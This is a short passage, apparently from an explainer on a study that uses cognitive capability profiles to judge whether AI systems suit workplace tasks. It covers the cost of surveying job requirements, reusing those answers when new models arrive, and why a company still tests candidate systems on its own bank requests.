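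Profiling is easier to justify if buyers can reuse the results. In the workplace study, the survey of what each job requires took about half an hour per employee, or roughly 205 hours for all 410. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* notes that when a new model arrives, companies can keep these answers and replace only the model's profile. The company choosing between Systems C and D would still need to run its own tests on bank requests, since a developer's broad category for email could easily hide System D's weakness.
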